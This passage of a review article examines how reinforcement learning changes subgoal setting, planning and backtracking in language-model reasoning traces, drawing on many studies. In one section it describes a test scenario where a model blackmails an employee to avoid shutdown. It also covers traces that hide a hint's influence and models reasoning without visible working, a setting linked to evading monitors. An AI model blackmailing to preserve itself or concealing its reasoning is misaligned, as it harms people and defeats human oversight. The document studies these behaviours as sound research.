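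None of these experiments shows which passages the models dropped. A shorter trace may contain fewer repeated checks but just as many subgoals. A model can also shorten a solution by learning to do several elementary steps at once.

### How much of the growth decomposition can explain

Decomposition can increase average response length during training if more responses use it. If the share of responses with subgoals rises from p to 100 per cent, and responses with and without subgoals each keep their usual length, the average grows by a factor of at most 1/p, however long the responses with subgoals are. For example, if half of the responses initially set a subgoal, the average can at most double, and it grows by only a third if responses with subgoals are twice as long as the others.

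Subgoal setting was rarer at first in the smallest Qwen models, so its spread could explain more of their growth in response length. If the share of responses with subgoals rose from 20 to 90 per cent, and those responses were twice as long as the rest, the average length would grow by 58 per cent. The spread of subgoals could explain R1-Zero's eightfold growth only if the base model set them in no more than one response in eight. Liu and colleagues print one response in which the base model does set a subgoal, beginning with a proposal to define the variables.

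Responses may also grow because the model sets more subgoals in each one. Stating the subgoals adds little length, since they rose from only 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of steps in Apriel-Reasoner during training. The work that follows them adds more. Suppose each subgoal leads to ten extra steps. If a trace doubles from 100 to 200 steps and its share of subgoals rises as it did in Apriel-Reasoner, the number of steps due to subgoals rises from about 5 to 31. Decomposition would then explain about a quarter of the growth. If each subgoal led to only three extra steps, it would explain less than a tenth.

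These calculations are rough and use assumed figures, but together with the training runs they suggest that decomposition is a substantial cause of longer responses in some small models and a minor one in most larger models. Measuring this directly would require traces of the model answering the same questions before and after training, with each plan linked to the steps that carry it out, as in the graphs of Lee and colleagues. One could then count how many of the added tokens belong to those steps and how many to repeated checks, restarts and text after the answer.

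## Tests that separate planning from carrying out a plan

A trained model may get more answers right because it chooses better subgoals, or because it makes fewer mistakes on the way to the same ones. Counts of subgoals cannot separate these causes, and neither can accuracy. Suppose that a model attempts 100 problems and never reaches a right answer from a wrong plan. Before training, it chooses the right plan for 60 problems and carries out half of those plans correctly. Training could raise its accuracy from 30 to 50 per cent in either of two ways:

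| | Before training | Better execution only | Better planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with the right plan | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Right plans carried out correctly | 30 of 60 (50%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Accuracy | 30% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, the model still chooses the right plan 60 per cent of the time. The whole gain comes from execution, which improves from 50 to 83 per cent.

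Two groups tried to find out which column describes GRPO. One graded the plan and the execution separately in finished solutions, and the other gave models a ready-made plan and measured the difference it made.

### Grading plans and execution

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divide mathematical problem solving into planning (working out which steps a problem needs), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (finding and correcting errors). They measured only planning and execution. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems, then tested them on 500 others. The models had already been instruction-tuned, so this was not zero RL.

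GPT-4.1-mini reduced each reference solution to a few general steps, without the mathematical details. It then checked whether each of 64 solutions per problem from each model attempted that approach and, if so, whether it avoided critical errors. The *plan grade* is the share of solutions that attempt the approach, and the *execution grade* is the share of those that carry it out without critical errors.

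Even the smallest model found a valid plan for most problems. Execution depended much more on model size than planning did, and GRPO improved execution more than planning in all three models. After GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model made fewer elementary mistakes, such as giving a triangle six sides, and fewer basic errors of logic, but its mistakes about high-school mathematics hardly declined. Qin and colleagues also trained separate models on each of seven subjects, such as algebra or geometry. Performance across subjects improved by about the same amount whichever subject a model was trained on. This suggests that the models became more reliable in general and did not learn new methods for particular kinds of problem.

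The plan grade measures the choice of approach, not subgoal setting. A solution that never states a subgoal can get full marks for planning if it takes the expected steps, and a solution that uses a different valid method can fail. In one published example, the grader marked a plan as wrong because the model tested a possible root instead of simplifying the equation. Qin and colleagues argue that most of these problems have only one natural approach, of three or four steps. That makes grading easier but leaves little room for planning to improve.

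### The coverage wall

Qin and colleagues also looked at which problems the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved more often after GRPO training. On the training set, its success rate rose most, by 45 points, on problems it had previously solved in about 40 per cent of attempts. On the test set, it rose most, by about 35 points, on problems it had previously solved about 60 per cent of the time. Of the problems it had never solved before, the trained model solved two in a sample of the training set and none in the test set. The researchers call this limit a *coverage wall*.

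They define coverage as pass@64 at the best sampling temperature. Temperature controls how much a model's choice of tokens varies. Before GRPO training, the model did much worse on easy problems at high temperatures, but afterwards its accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. The training made the model's usual solutions more robust to random variation without significantly raising coverage.

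Qin and colleagues attribute the wall to weak planning, but their plan grades do not establish this. A model that always chooses the right plan but often makes mistakes in single steps could also fail all 64 attempts at a long problem. Plan grades for only the unsolved problems would be better evidence than an average over all 500.

### A task that shows when training gets past the wall

To control a model's training data, researchers built an artificial task with 20 states and 20 actions. The model must start from a given state and apply between 5 and 10 actions in order. In pretraining, it has to memorise a table of where each action leads from each state. The question does not name the actions, but gives a second sequence of numbers from which the model can infer them. For example, if this sequence goes from 4 to 11, and only action 7 makes that change, the next action must be 7. Inferring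 the actions corresponds to planning, and applying them corresponds to execution.

During pretraining, the question also contained hints that often matched the right action. In the later training and test problems, the hints were random, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes. After pretraining, a small transformer solved about 40 per cent of new problems. Training it with GRPO on 128 problems again improved accuracy at high temperatures a lot but raised pass@128 only slightly.

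Coverage rose much more after any one of three changes: making the pretraining hints uninformative, reducing the number of possible actions, or using four times as many problems for GRPO. Qin and colleagues conclude that training can overcome the limit on coverage when a model finds new actions by exploring and can reuse them in similar problems.

The size of the table may explain why training on more problems helped. The table has 400 entries, and 128 problems contain about 960 steps. If every entry were equally likely to come up, about 9 per cent would never appear in those 128 problems. With 512 problems, almost all would appear. A correct entry is also useful in many other problems, which may be less true of a step in a competition proof.

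The task supports the claim about coverage better than the claim about planning. Each solution lists the chosen actions and the resulting states, which could be graded separately, but the published results score only whole solutions. They therefore don't distinguish a model that infers the wrong action from one that infers the right action but recalls the wrong resulting state.

### Giving the model a plan

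Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the opposite approach with a set of tests called SPARKLE. If a model fails because it cannot plan, giving it a plan should help. They collected 2,564 problems from five mathematics tests and used GPT-4.1 to turn each reference solution into an outline of steps, a list of relevant facts and a series of subproblems. A second model checked the results, and graduate students then reviewed them.

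They compared the base model Qwen-2.5-Math-7B with two trained versions. The Stage 1 model was trained with GRPO on 40,000 problems. The Stage 2 model was trained further on 5,700 problems that Stage 1 could not solve in 20 attempts, often with part of the solution in the prompt. On AIME 2024, the base model scored 16.7 per cent, Stage 1 scored 46.7 per cent and Stage 2 scored 50.4 per cent.

The base model did worse on four of the five tests when the prompt included a valid plan. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The trained models stayed level or improved slightly, except on AIME 2024, where the Stage 2 model's score fell from 50.4 to 47.9 per cent. Wang, Ming and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps models form and follow their own strategies, which a human plan may not fit.

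The AIME result is weak support for this. Over eight attempts at each of 30 problems, correct answers fell only from 121 to 115. The published example of a harmful plan also looks more like a failure of execution. For a game where players remove one or four tokens from a stack, the plan is to work out small cases, find the pattern in the losing positions and count them. This plan is right, and the model finds that 5 is a losing position. But it then includes only numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it counts 405 positions instead of 809.

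The base model may do worse with any extra text in its prompt, not just plans. It also lost 5.4 points on average when the prompt included relevant facts, whereas Stage 1 gained 4.3 points and Stage 2 gained 4.2. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would help test this explanation. Of the trained models, Stage 1 gives clearer evidence of robustness, because Stage 2 was trained with partial solutions in its prompts.

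There are two possible explanations for why a plan hardly helped the trained models. They may already have had an equally good plan, in which case execution was the main obstacle, as Qin and colleagues argue. Or they may have needed a better plan but been unable to use the one they were given. SPARKLE does not distinguish between these explanations because it does not grade the plans that the models chose for themselves.

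A plan can also make execution easier, which makes the two harder to separate. In one word problem, the base model calculated 16 − 3 − 4 as 12. With a plan that first found how many eggs were used and then how many were left, it calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and then 16 − 7 = 9. The model had set up the right calculation without the plan, but the smaller steps prevented the arithmetic error. In the opening table, this would count as better execution, even though a change of plan caused it.

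### Solving the parts of a problem

The subproblem test gives the model one question at a time, together with the correct answers to the earlier ones. A problem counts as solved only if every part is right. On AIME 2024, the scores were much lower than for the original problems:

| Model | Original problem | All subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| SPARKLE Stage 2 | 50.4% | 17.5% |

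Wang, Ming and colleagues conclude that even trained models struggle with detailed decomposition. However, requiring every part to be right lowers the score sharply. If each problem had five parts and success on each were independent, a model that solved 71 per cent of the parts would complete about 18 per cent of the problems. The base model's score of 3.3 per cent would mean that it solved about 51 per cent of the parts. On these assumptions, training made the model considerably better at solving the parts.

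Some subproblems may also be harder to grade than the original problem. One published subproblem requires an upper bound on a number, but many bounds are valid, so a grader with a single reference answer could mark a correct one wrong. A model may also solve the original problem without using the bound. Because the test supplies the subquestions, it measures whether a model can answer them, not whether it can choose good ones itself.

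### Why these results conflict with the two-phase account

In their two-phase account, Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gains late in training to planning. The choice of models probably does not explain their disagreement with Qin and colleagues. Both groups trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, but if anything, that should have favoured planning, since some instruction-tuned models had little or no execution phase.

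Training length and difficulty are more plausible explanations. Qin and colleagues' runs converged within 100 steps on problems for which the models usually had a valid plan from the start. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained on harder problem collections and raised the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens when too many responses were cut short. Qin and colleagues may therefore have observed only the execution phase, and they expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions.

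The two groups also define planning differently. Qin and colleagues count a solution with the right approach but a critical mistake as a failure of execution. Wang, Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to classify conceptual errors and mistakes in self-critique under flawed high-level plans, and to put calculation, algebra and substitution errors in a separate category.

This difference in definitions alone could reverse the conclusion. In the opening example, 40 answers fail because of a wrong plan both before and after training, while execution failures fall from 30 to 10. Suppose that 15 of the original 30 execution failures were conceptual errors, and that training removed all 15 and 5 calculation errors. Under Wang, Xu and colleagues' definition, planning errors would fall from 55 to 40 and other errors only from 15 to 10. The same run would then look like evidence that planning drives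 improvement. Qin and colleagues did find fewer basic errors of logic after training, some of which might be planning errors under Wang, Xu and colleagues' definition. Grading the same answers under both definitions, early and late in one long run, would show how much of the conflict comes from the definitions.

### Evidence from 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where a trained model's choices matter, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO for 460 steps. They had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. These substitutions raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3 per cent.

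They then classified 9,099 substitutions in successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Ordinary content words made up 75 per cent of the substitutions, numbers 2.2 per cent, and opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" 2.1 per cent. These proportions do not settle whether the substitutions improved planning, because an ordinary word can change a plan. For example, writing "square" instead of "add" may commit the model to a different method.

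*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) seems to give clearer evidence for planning. In its experiments, a reasoning model takes over from a base model at selected points, and the tokens it writes there include a disproportionate share of planning words. But the planning category includes "first", "next" and "then", which can also introduce a calculation. The comparison also leaves out every token that fits neither the planning nor the arithmetic category. The share of planning words could therefore be high even if most of the reasoning model's tokens were ordinary content words, as they were in Zhang and colleagues' results.

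Changing the guidance during training is a more direct test of whether better planning can help. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO that use the same training problems and outcome reward. Both ask the model to plan, but one also names mathematical strategies, such as breaking a problem into subgoals. Naming the strategies raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 7.0 points in three models, so asking for a plan alone had left room for improvement. The largest gain was in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 42.8 to 49.8 per cent. Its pass@16 rose less, from 69.7 to 72.1 per cent, which suggests that much of the benefit came from solving the same problems more reliably. Better subgoals may have helped partly by making each step easier to carry out.

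## Whether written subgoals affect the answer

A model can write down a subgoal that has no effect on what follows. It might have reached the same answer without it, or it might ignore the subgoal and do something else. This can't be detected by counting subgoals, so researchers change a sentence in a trace, let the model continue from that point, and see whether its final answers change.

### Deleting, replacing and resampling a sentence

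The simplest test is to delete a sentence from the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. But the model may write the same thing again a line later, so the answer can stay the same even if the idea was essential. Another test is to replace the sentence with one the researcher wrote or took from another trace, but the new sentence may fit so badly that the model ignores it.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) measured how much the source of an inserted sentence matters, using a scenario in which a model can blackmail the employee who is about to shut it down. Sentences meant to discourage blackmail hardly changed how often the model did it when they were handwritten or taken from other traces. The researchers then had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated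 blackmail. So if a handwritten edit changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the original sentence had no effect.

Resampling avoids the problem by using only text that the model itself would write. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model finish it 100 times, then cut it just after the sentence and did the same. From the first set they dropped the continuations that began with a near copy of the original sentence. They call the remaining difference between the two sets of answers the sentence's *counterfactual importance*:

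importance = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is present, and q(a) is the share when the model has written something different in its place.

### One subgoal, resampled

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, starts with a plan to multiply the number of base-16 digits by 4, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

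In sentence 12 the model writes that it should check this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it sets a more definite subgoal, to find the number's decimal value and then work out how many bits that value needs. It calculates 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 bits.

The share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues print five sentences that the model wrote in its place:

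| What the model wrote instead of sentence 13 | Final answer |
|---|---|
| It will convert the number to decimal first | Right |
| It will convert the number step by step | Right |
| The first digit is 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| It will convert the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| It will think about the conversion process | Wrong |

The first alternative is almost the same as the original, so the filter would probably remove it. The third contains the fact that explains the mistake, but that attempt still failed.

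Suppose that 80 per cent of continuations with sentence 13 give the answer 19 bits and 20 per cent give 20 bits, and that without the sentence the shares are 40 and 60 per cent. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence had instead lowered accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent, the importance would be about 0.33. The measure is never negative, so a sentence that lowers accuracy can score nearly as high as one that raises it.

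An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method misses sentence 13 because the model has announced the conversion there but not yet done it. It makes calculations look like the most important sentences, even when an earlier plan made them almost inevitable.

Resampling compares sentence 13 with what the model would otherwise have written, which is often another plan. It therefore measures the effect of choosing this particular subgoal, not of setting subgoals in general. The plan to multiply by 4 was also a subgoal, and it led to the wrong answer.

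### Which kinds of sentence matter most

Bogdan and colleagues applied the test to 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function, and calculation was the largest category (32.7 per cent). Plans made up 15.5 per cent, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, made up 14.0 per cent. Both had consistently higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

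This is the best evidence that written plans influence answers in mathematics, but it comes from only ten problems, all chosen because the model solved them between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. A plan is less able to change the outcome on a problem that the model always solves. The comparison with calculations is also uneven, because the model usually repeats the same calculation when it rewrites one. This leaves few different continuations to compare and makes the estimate for calculations noisy.

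The category of plans is also broader than subgoal setting, and some of the labels are doubtful. In the base-16 trace, the model suggests that leading zeros are not counted. GPT-4o labelled that sentence as a plan, although it explains an error.

A related measure comes closer to showing that a model follows its subgoals. It is the probability that a particular later sentence appears when an earlier one is present, minus the probability when the model has replaced the earlier one. In one problem, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of a later sentence that begins the count of 4s.

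That trace still ended in a wrong answer. The model followed a correct plan but made one counting error. It counted 48 pages whose numbers end in 4, when there are 49, and so got a difference of 89 instead of 90. A subgoal can therefore guide a solution without ensuring a correct answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off 512 of these heads, out of the model's 1,920, lowered accuracy on 32 problems from 64.1 to 27.7 per cent. Switching off 512 other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37.3 per cent. So these heads matter somewhat more than others, but that is only indirect evidence about whether plans affect the answer. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly, at 0.22, with its effect on later sentences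 in the resampling test.

All of these results come from a model that learned its behaviour by imitation. They show that written plans can affect the answer, but not whether reinforcement learning favours plans because of that effect.

### Plans that come back

Resampling one sentence can still understate its importance, since the model may return to the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it reappeared and counted how many removals it took before it stopped reappearing. They then measured importance using only the continuations in which the idea never came back.

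In the blackmail scenario, the simpler measure gave all types of sentence roughly equal importance, but the stricter one gave more to sentences that formed a plan. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision. The reasons a model writes down may therefore have little effect on its decision, even when its written plan does affect it.

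The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a sentence that proposes emailing the employee and threatening to expose his affair already contains most of the decision to blackmail him. A subgoal in mathematics usually doesn't determine the answer, so the effects there are probably smaller.

### Changes of approach in a million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used more than a million traces to test whether changing approach in the middle of a trace leads to better answers, as R1-Zero's "aha moment" had suggested. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. They tested each resulting model every 50 training steps, sampling eight answers to each question at each of four temperatures. For mathematics,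 this produced 320,000 traces from 500 problems and 20 checkpoints. They also trained two larger models on mathematics.

A trace counted as containing a *shift* only if it included a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had really changed its approach. On mathematics, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79 out of 1).

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
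|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Shifts were rare and did not become more frequent or reliably helpful during training. Across all three tasks, the smallest model was right in 2.6 per cent of traces with a shift and 16.4 per cent of those without one. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because about 83 per cent of the model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. The figures for mathematics are more informative. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more often right, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same clue.

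The same correction in mathematics reduced the gap for the smallest model from 18 points to 8. Much of the raw gap therefore arose because the model changed its approach more often on problems it tended to get wrong.

The remaining 8-point gap could arise even if shifts do not cause failure, because the model may shift more often when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose attempts that start well succeed 60 per cent of the time without a shift. When an attempt starts badly, the model changes its approach, which raises its chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent. Traces with a shift would then be 40 points less accurate than the others, even though every shift helped. Resampling from just before each shift would separate the two explanations, because continuations with and without the shift would share the same bad start.

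The finding about frequency also rests on limited evidence. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31 to 35 per cent in 950 steps. By contrast, "wait" became common in R1-Zero only after step 8,000, and backtracking rose sharply in Zeng and colleagues' much larger Mistral model. The lack of a rise in these short runs is therefore not good evidence about longer ones.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but those results are hard to use. They give its rate of shifts as 4.96 per cent in one place and at most 0.25 per cent in another. Its accuracy of about 54 per cent without a shift is also far below the 90 per cent that R1-Zero reached on the hardest MATH problems, so the set-up may have held it back.

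### Reconsidering on request

The same models did benefit from being told to reconsider. After an ordinary first answer, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each question again with an added instruction to wait, reconsider and think the problem through step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

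The gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain, meaning that its probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens. Shifts that the model made unprompted were not reliably helpful even then, so a model writing "wait" seems to be a poor indication that reconsidering is worthwhile.

It is less clear that reconsidering produced the gain. The instruction also asked the model to work step by step, which can help on a first attempt too. Rerunning the questions with only the step-by-step request would show how much the rest of the instruction contributed.

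For backtracking, these results weaken any argument that more frequent reflective language means better self-correction. They do not contradict Bogdan and colleagues' finding that backtracking is influential, because that study's measure does not distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The models also differ a great deal. One wrote traces of 144 sentences after being trained to imitate R1, while the others received only brief GRPO training.

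The study provides little evidence about subgoals. A model that sets a good subgoal in its first sentence and pursues it to the end has made no shift. A model can also change its approach and keep the same subgoal. In the second Countdown solution at the start, the model gives up on one way of making 8 and tries another, but its subgoal is still to make 8.

### Do traces mean what they appear to mean?

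A written subgoal could change the answer without working as a subgoal. Kambhampati (2025), in *Position*, objects to treating the text before an answer as a record of thought. He argues that doing so is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work. His objection covers the raw text that a model produces on the way to a solution, but not explanations written afterwards or the results of tools that the model calls.

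In *Beyond Semantics*, the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems whose solution steps a program can check. Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right answer. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well, and did better on problems unlike those in training. The intermediate text evidently helped these models even though it meant nothing to a human reader.

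This shows that traces can be useful without being meaningful. The traces of language models may still be meaningful, because those models first learn from an enormous amount of text in which "first I need the decimal value" usually precedes a calculation of the decimal value. The small models had no such text. In Gandhi and colleagues' test with placeholder tokens, meaningless text was also not an equal substitute for meaningful text in language models.

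The resampling results only partly address this objection, since changing a meaningless trace might also change the final answer. The book problem is better evidence, because the plan made the particular task it named, counting the 4s, more likely. There would be no reason to expect this if the plan's words had no connection with their ordinary meaning. Repeating that test on many subgoals, and checking whether each one leads to its own task and not to another, would address the dispute more directly than measuring accuracy.

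Sceptics can also point to traces that omit something important. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, a model may choose B after a trace that never mentions the professor. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which such a hint worked. For each, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt that contained no hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

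Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. In their view, the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. The word "wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. If the model had picked B and then made up a justification, one might expect another run, given the copied text but not the hint, to notice the flaws and recover. Instead, the copied text biased that run too.

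On this view, the trace has a causal role but is incomplete. A subgoal may direct the work that follows even if the trace omits or misrepresents why the model chose it. The causal role matters more for explaining where subgoal setting comes from, because a reward for correct answers can favour subgoals for their effect only if they have one.

### Subgoals that are never written

A transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps without writing anything down, though stronger models can carry out more. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the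 figure was at most about 6 minutes.

The absence of a written subgoal is poor evidence that a model did not break the problem down, which limits comparisons between base and trained models. A base model that states no subgoal may still have used an intermediate target internally, and a trained model that states more subgoals may only be writing out steps that it previously took without writing them.

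## Experiments that add reasoning behaviours before training

To test whether a reasoning habit affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, researchers first fine-tune the model briefly on examples of that habit, then run reinforcement learning and compare the results. They call this initial fine-tuning *priming*. Editing a finished trace, by contrast, can show whether a subgoal affects one answer.

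### Two similar models with different results

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps with the same settings. Half of the puzzles had three starting numbers and half had four. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. They used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in a response, and measures each token's advantage against that prediction. GRPO instead compares answers within a group.

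Both models scored poorly at first. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer responses and solve more puzzles. It ended at about 60 per cent, while Llama reached only about 30 per cent. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, whereas Llama rarely used any of the four behaviours throughout training. Qwen had also used all four more often than Llama before training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama generally used them more than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

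This comparison alone cannot show that the behaviours caused the difference in results, because Qwen and Llama were also pretrained on different data and may differ in arithmetic ability. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours within each model.

### Priming with chosen behaviours

The researchers instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to attempt 1,200 Countdown puzzles using only certain behaviours. This produced five sets of traces: one with all four behaviours, one with backtracking alone, and three that paired backtracking with one of the others. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples from a single set, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

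There were also two control sets, one with empty traces and one with traces of placeholder tokens that were as long as the traces with all four behaviours. A further set showed all four behaviours but contained only attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

| Llama's training before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty traces | About 30 to 35% |
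| Placeholder traces | About 30 to 35% |
| Backtracking, alone or with one other behaviour | Large improvement |
| All four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | Same as with correct answers |

The placeholder control rules out length as the explanation. Priming could also do harm. After fine-tuning on empty traces, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours it had used before.

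The result with wrong answers makes sense because reinforcement learning checks answers, so it can correct a model that has learned to give wrong ones. It can less easily get a model to continue after a failed attempt if the model always stops at the first one.

The controls do not separate the effect of the four behaviours from the effect of seeing worked solutions. The primed models had seen 1,000 Countdown puzzles worked through in detail, whereas the control models had seen placeholder traces with no arithmetic. A closer control would train models on fluent solutions that lack the four behaviours.

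The sets also don't test subgoal setting by itself, because all five include backtracking. Despite its name, the "backtracking only" set probably includes some checking of results too, since a solver has to notice that a result has missed the target before giving up on it.

### Adding the behaviours to pretraining text

Because priming on Countdown traces might teach a model only how to play Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They took documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to sort them into one set that showed the reasoning behaviours and another that showed almost none. The same model then rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, about 1/700,000 of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

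They continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other and then trained it on Countdown. With the behaviour-rich text, Llama did about as well as Qwen and used the behaviours frequently throughout training. With the control text, it improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

This is stronger evidence than the priming runs, because the two sets match in format and amount of mathematics, and neither consists of Countdown solutions. However, only the instructions for the behaviour-rich set told Qwen-2.5-32B to include the target behaviours in the rewritten thoughts, so some of the backtracking and subgoals that Llama was trained on may have come from Qwen-2.5-32B rather than the original web pages. The experiment shows that a small amount of suitable text is enough to change what reinforcement learning achieves, but not that ordinary web pages would have had the same effect.

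### Why training weakened subgoal setting

The result most relevant to emergence comes from the Llama model primed with all four behaviours, in which backtracking and verification became more frequent during reinforcement learning while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But when the priming traces paired either subgoal setting or backward chaining with backtracking only, that behaviour persisted through training.

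So a reward for correct answers can make a model set fewer subgoals even as it learns to solve more problems. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning keeps useful behaviours and suppresses others, and that a behaviour's usefulness probably depends on the task. They did not test why subgoal setting declined, so the explanations below are inferences.

One possible explanation is that search works well on Countdown. With three starting numbers there are only 108 sequences of operations, many of them equivalent. If an attempt takes about 25 tokens, the 1,024-token limit leaves room for about 40 attempts, enough to cover much of the search space. Stating a subgoal uses tokens that could go towards another attempt, and the subgoal may be unreachable.

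Another is that the judge counts only explicit statements. A model can make 8 and then multiply by 4 without first writing "I need 8". Late in training, Qwen stopped describing its checks in words, and Llama may have stopped describing its subgoals in the same way.

Neither explanation is enough, because both apply equally to the runs in which subgoal setting survived, which used the same puzzles, token limit and judge. Those runs differed in the other behaviours their priming traces contained.

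Perhaps verification and subgoals are partly substitutes. Suppose a model that checks every attempt solves 60 per cent of puzzles without stating subgoals, but only 50 per cent when it states them, because writing them leaves it with fewer attempts. Training will then make subgoals rarer. A model that has not learned to check explicitly may search more aimlessly, so having a target could help it. If it solves 30 per cent of puzzles without subgoals and 40 per cent with them, training will make subgoals more common.

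The model may instead have learned backtracking and subgoal setting together. When Claude could use only these two behaviours, it may have begun most new attempts by stating a new subgoal. Reinforcing the decision to start again would then also reinforce the subgoal that followed, whether or not it helped. This would fit the theory that GRPO makes any habit that accompanies success more common. Deleting the subgoals from traces in the paired run and letting the model continue would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell, the subgoals were helping the model reach correct answers.

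Subgoal setting changed in the opposite direction in the smallest Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues trained on ordinary mathematics problems. The two results suggest that an outcome reward does not favour subgoal setting in general, and that its effect depends on the problems and on the model's other reasoning behaviours.

### How many backtracks to show

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran an experiment that supplies the closer control. They used search programs to write the priming traces, which let them choose how often each trace entered a wrong branch, returned to the last good decision and continued. A trace with no backtracks simply gives the right steps in order. They tested three kinds of puzzle: Countdown with four to six numbers, Sudoku, and Arc-1D, in which the solver infers a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. These are the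 results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after priming and reinforcement learning:

| Backtracks in each priming trace | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

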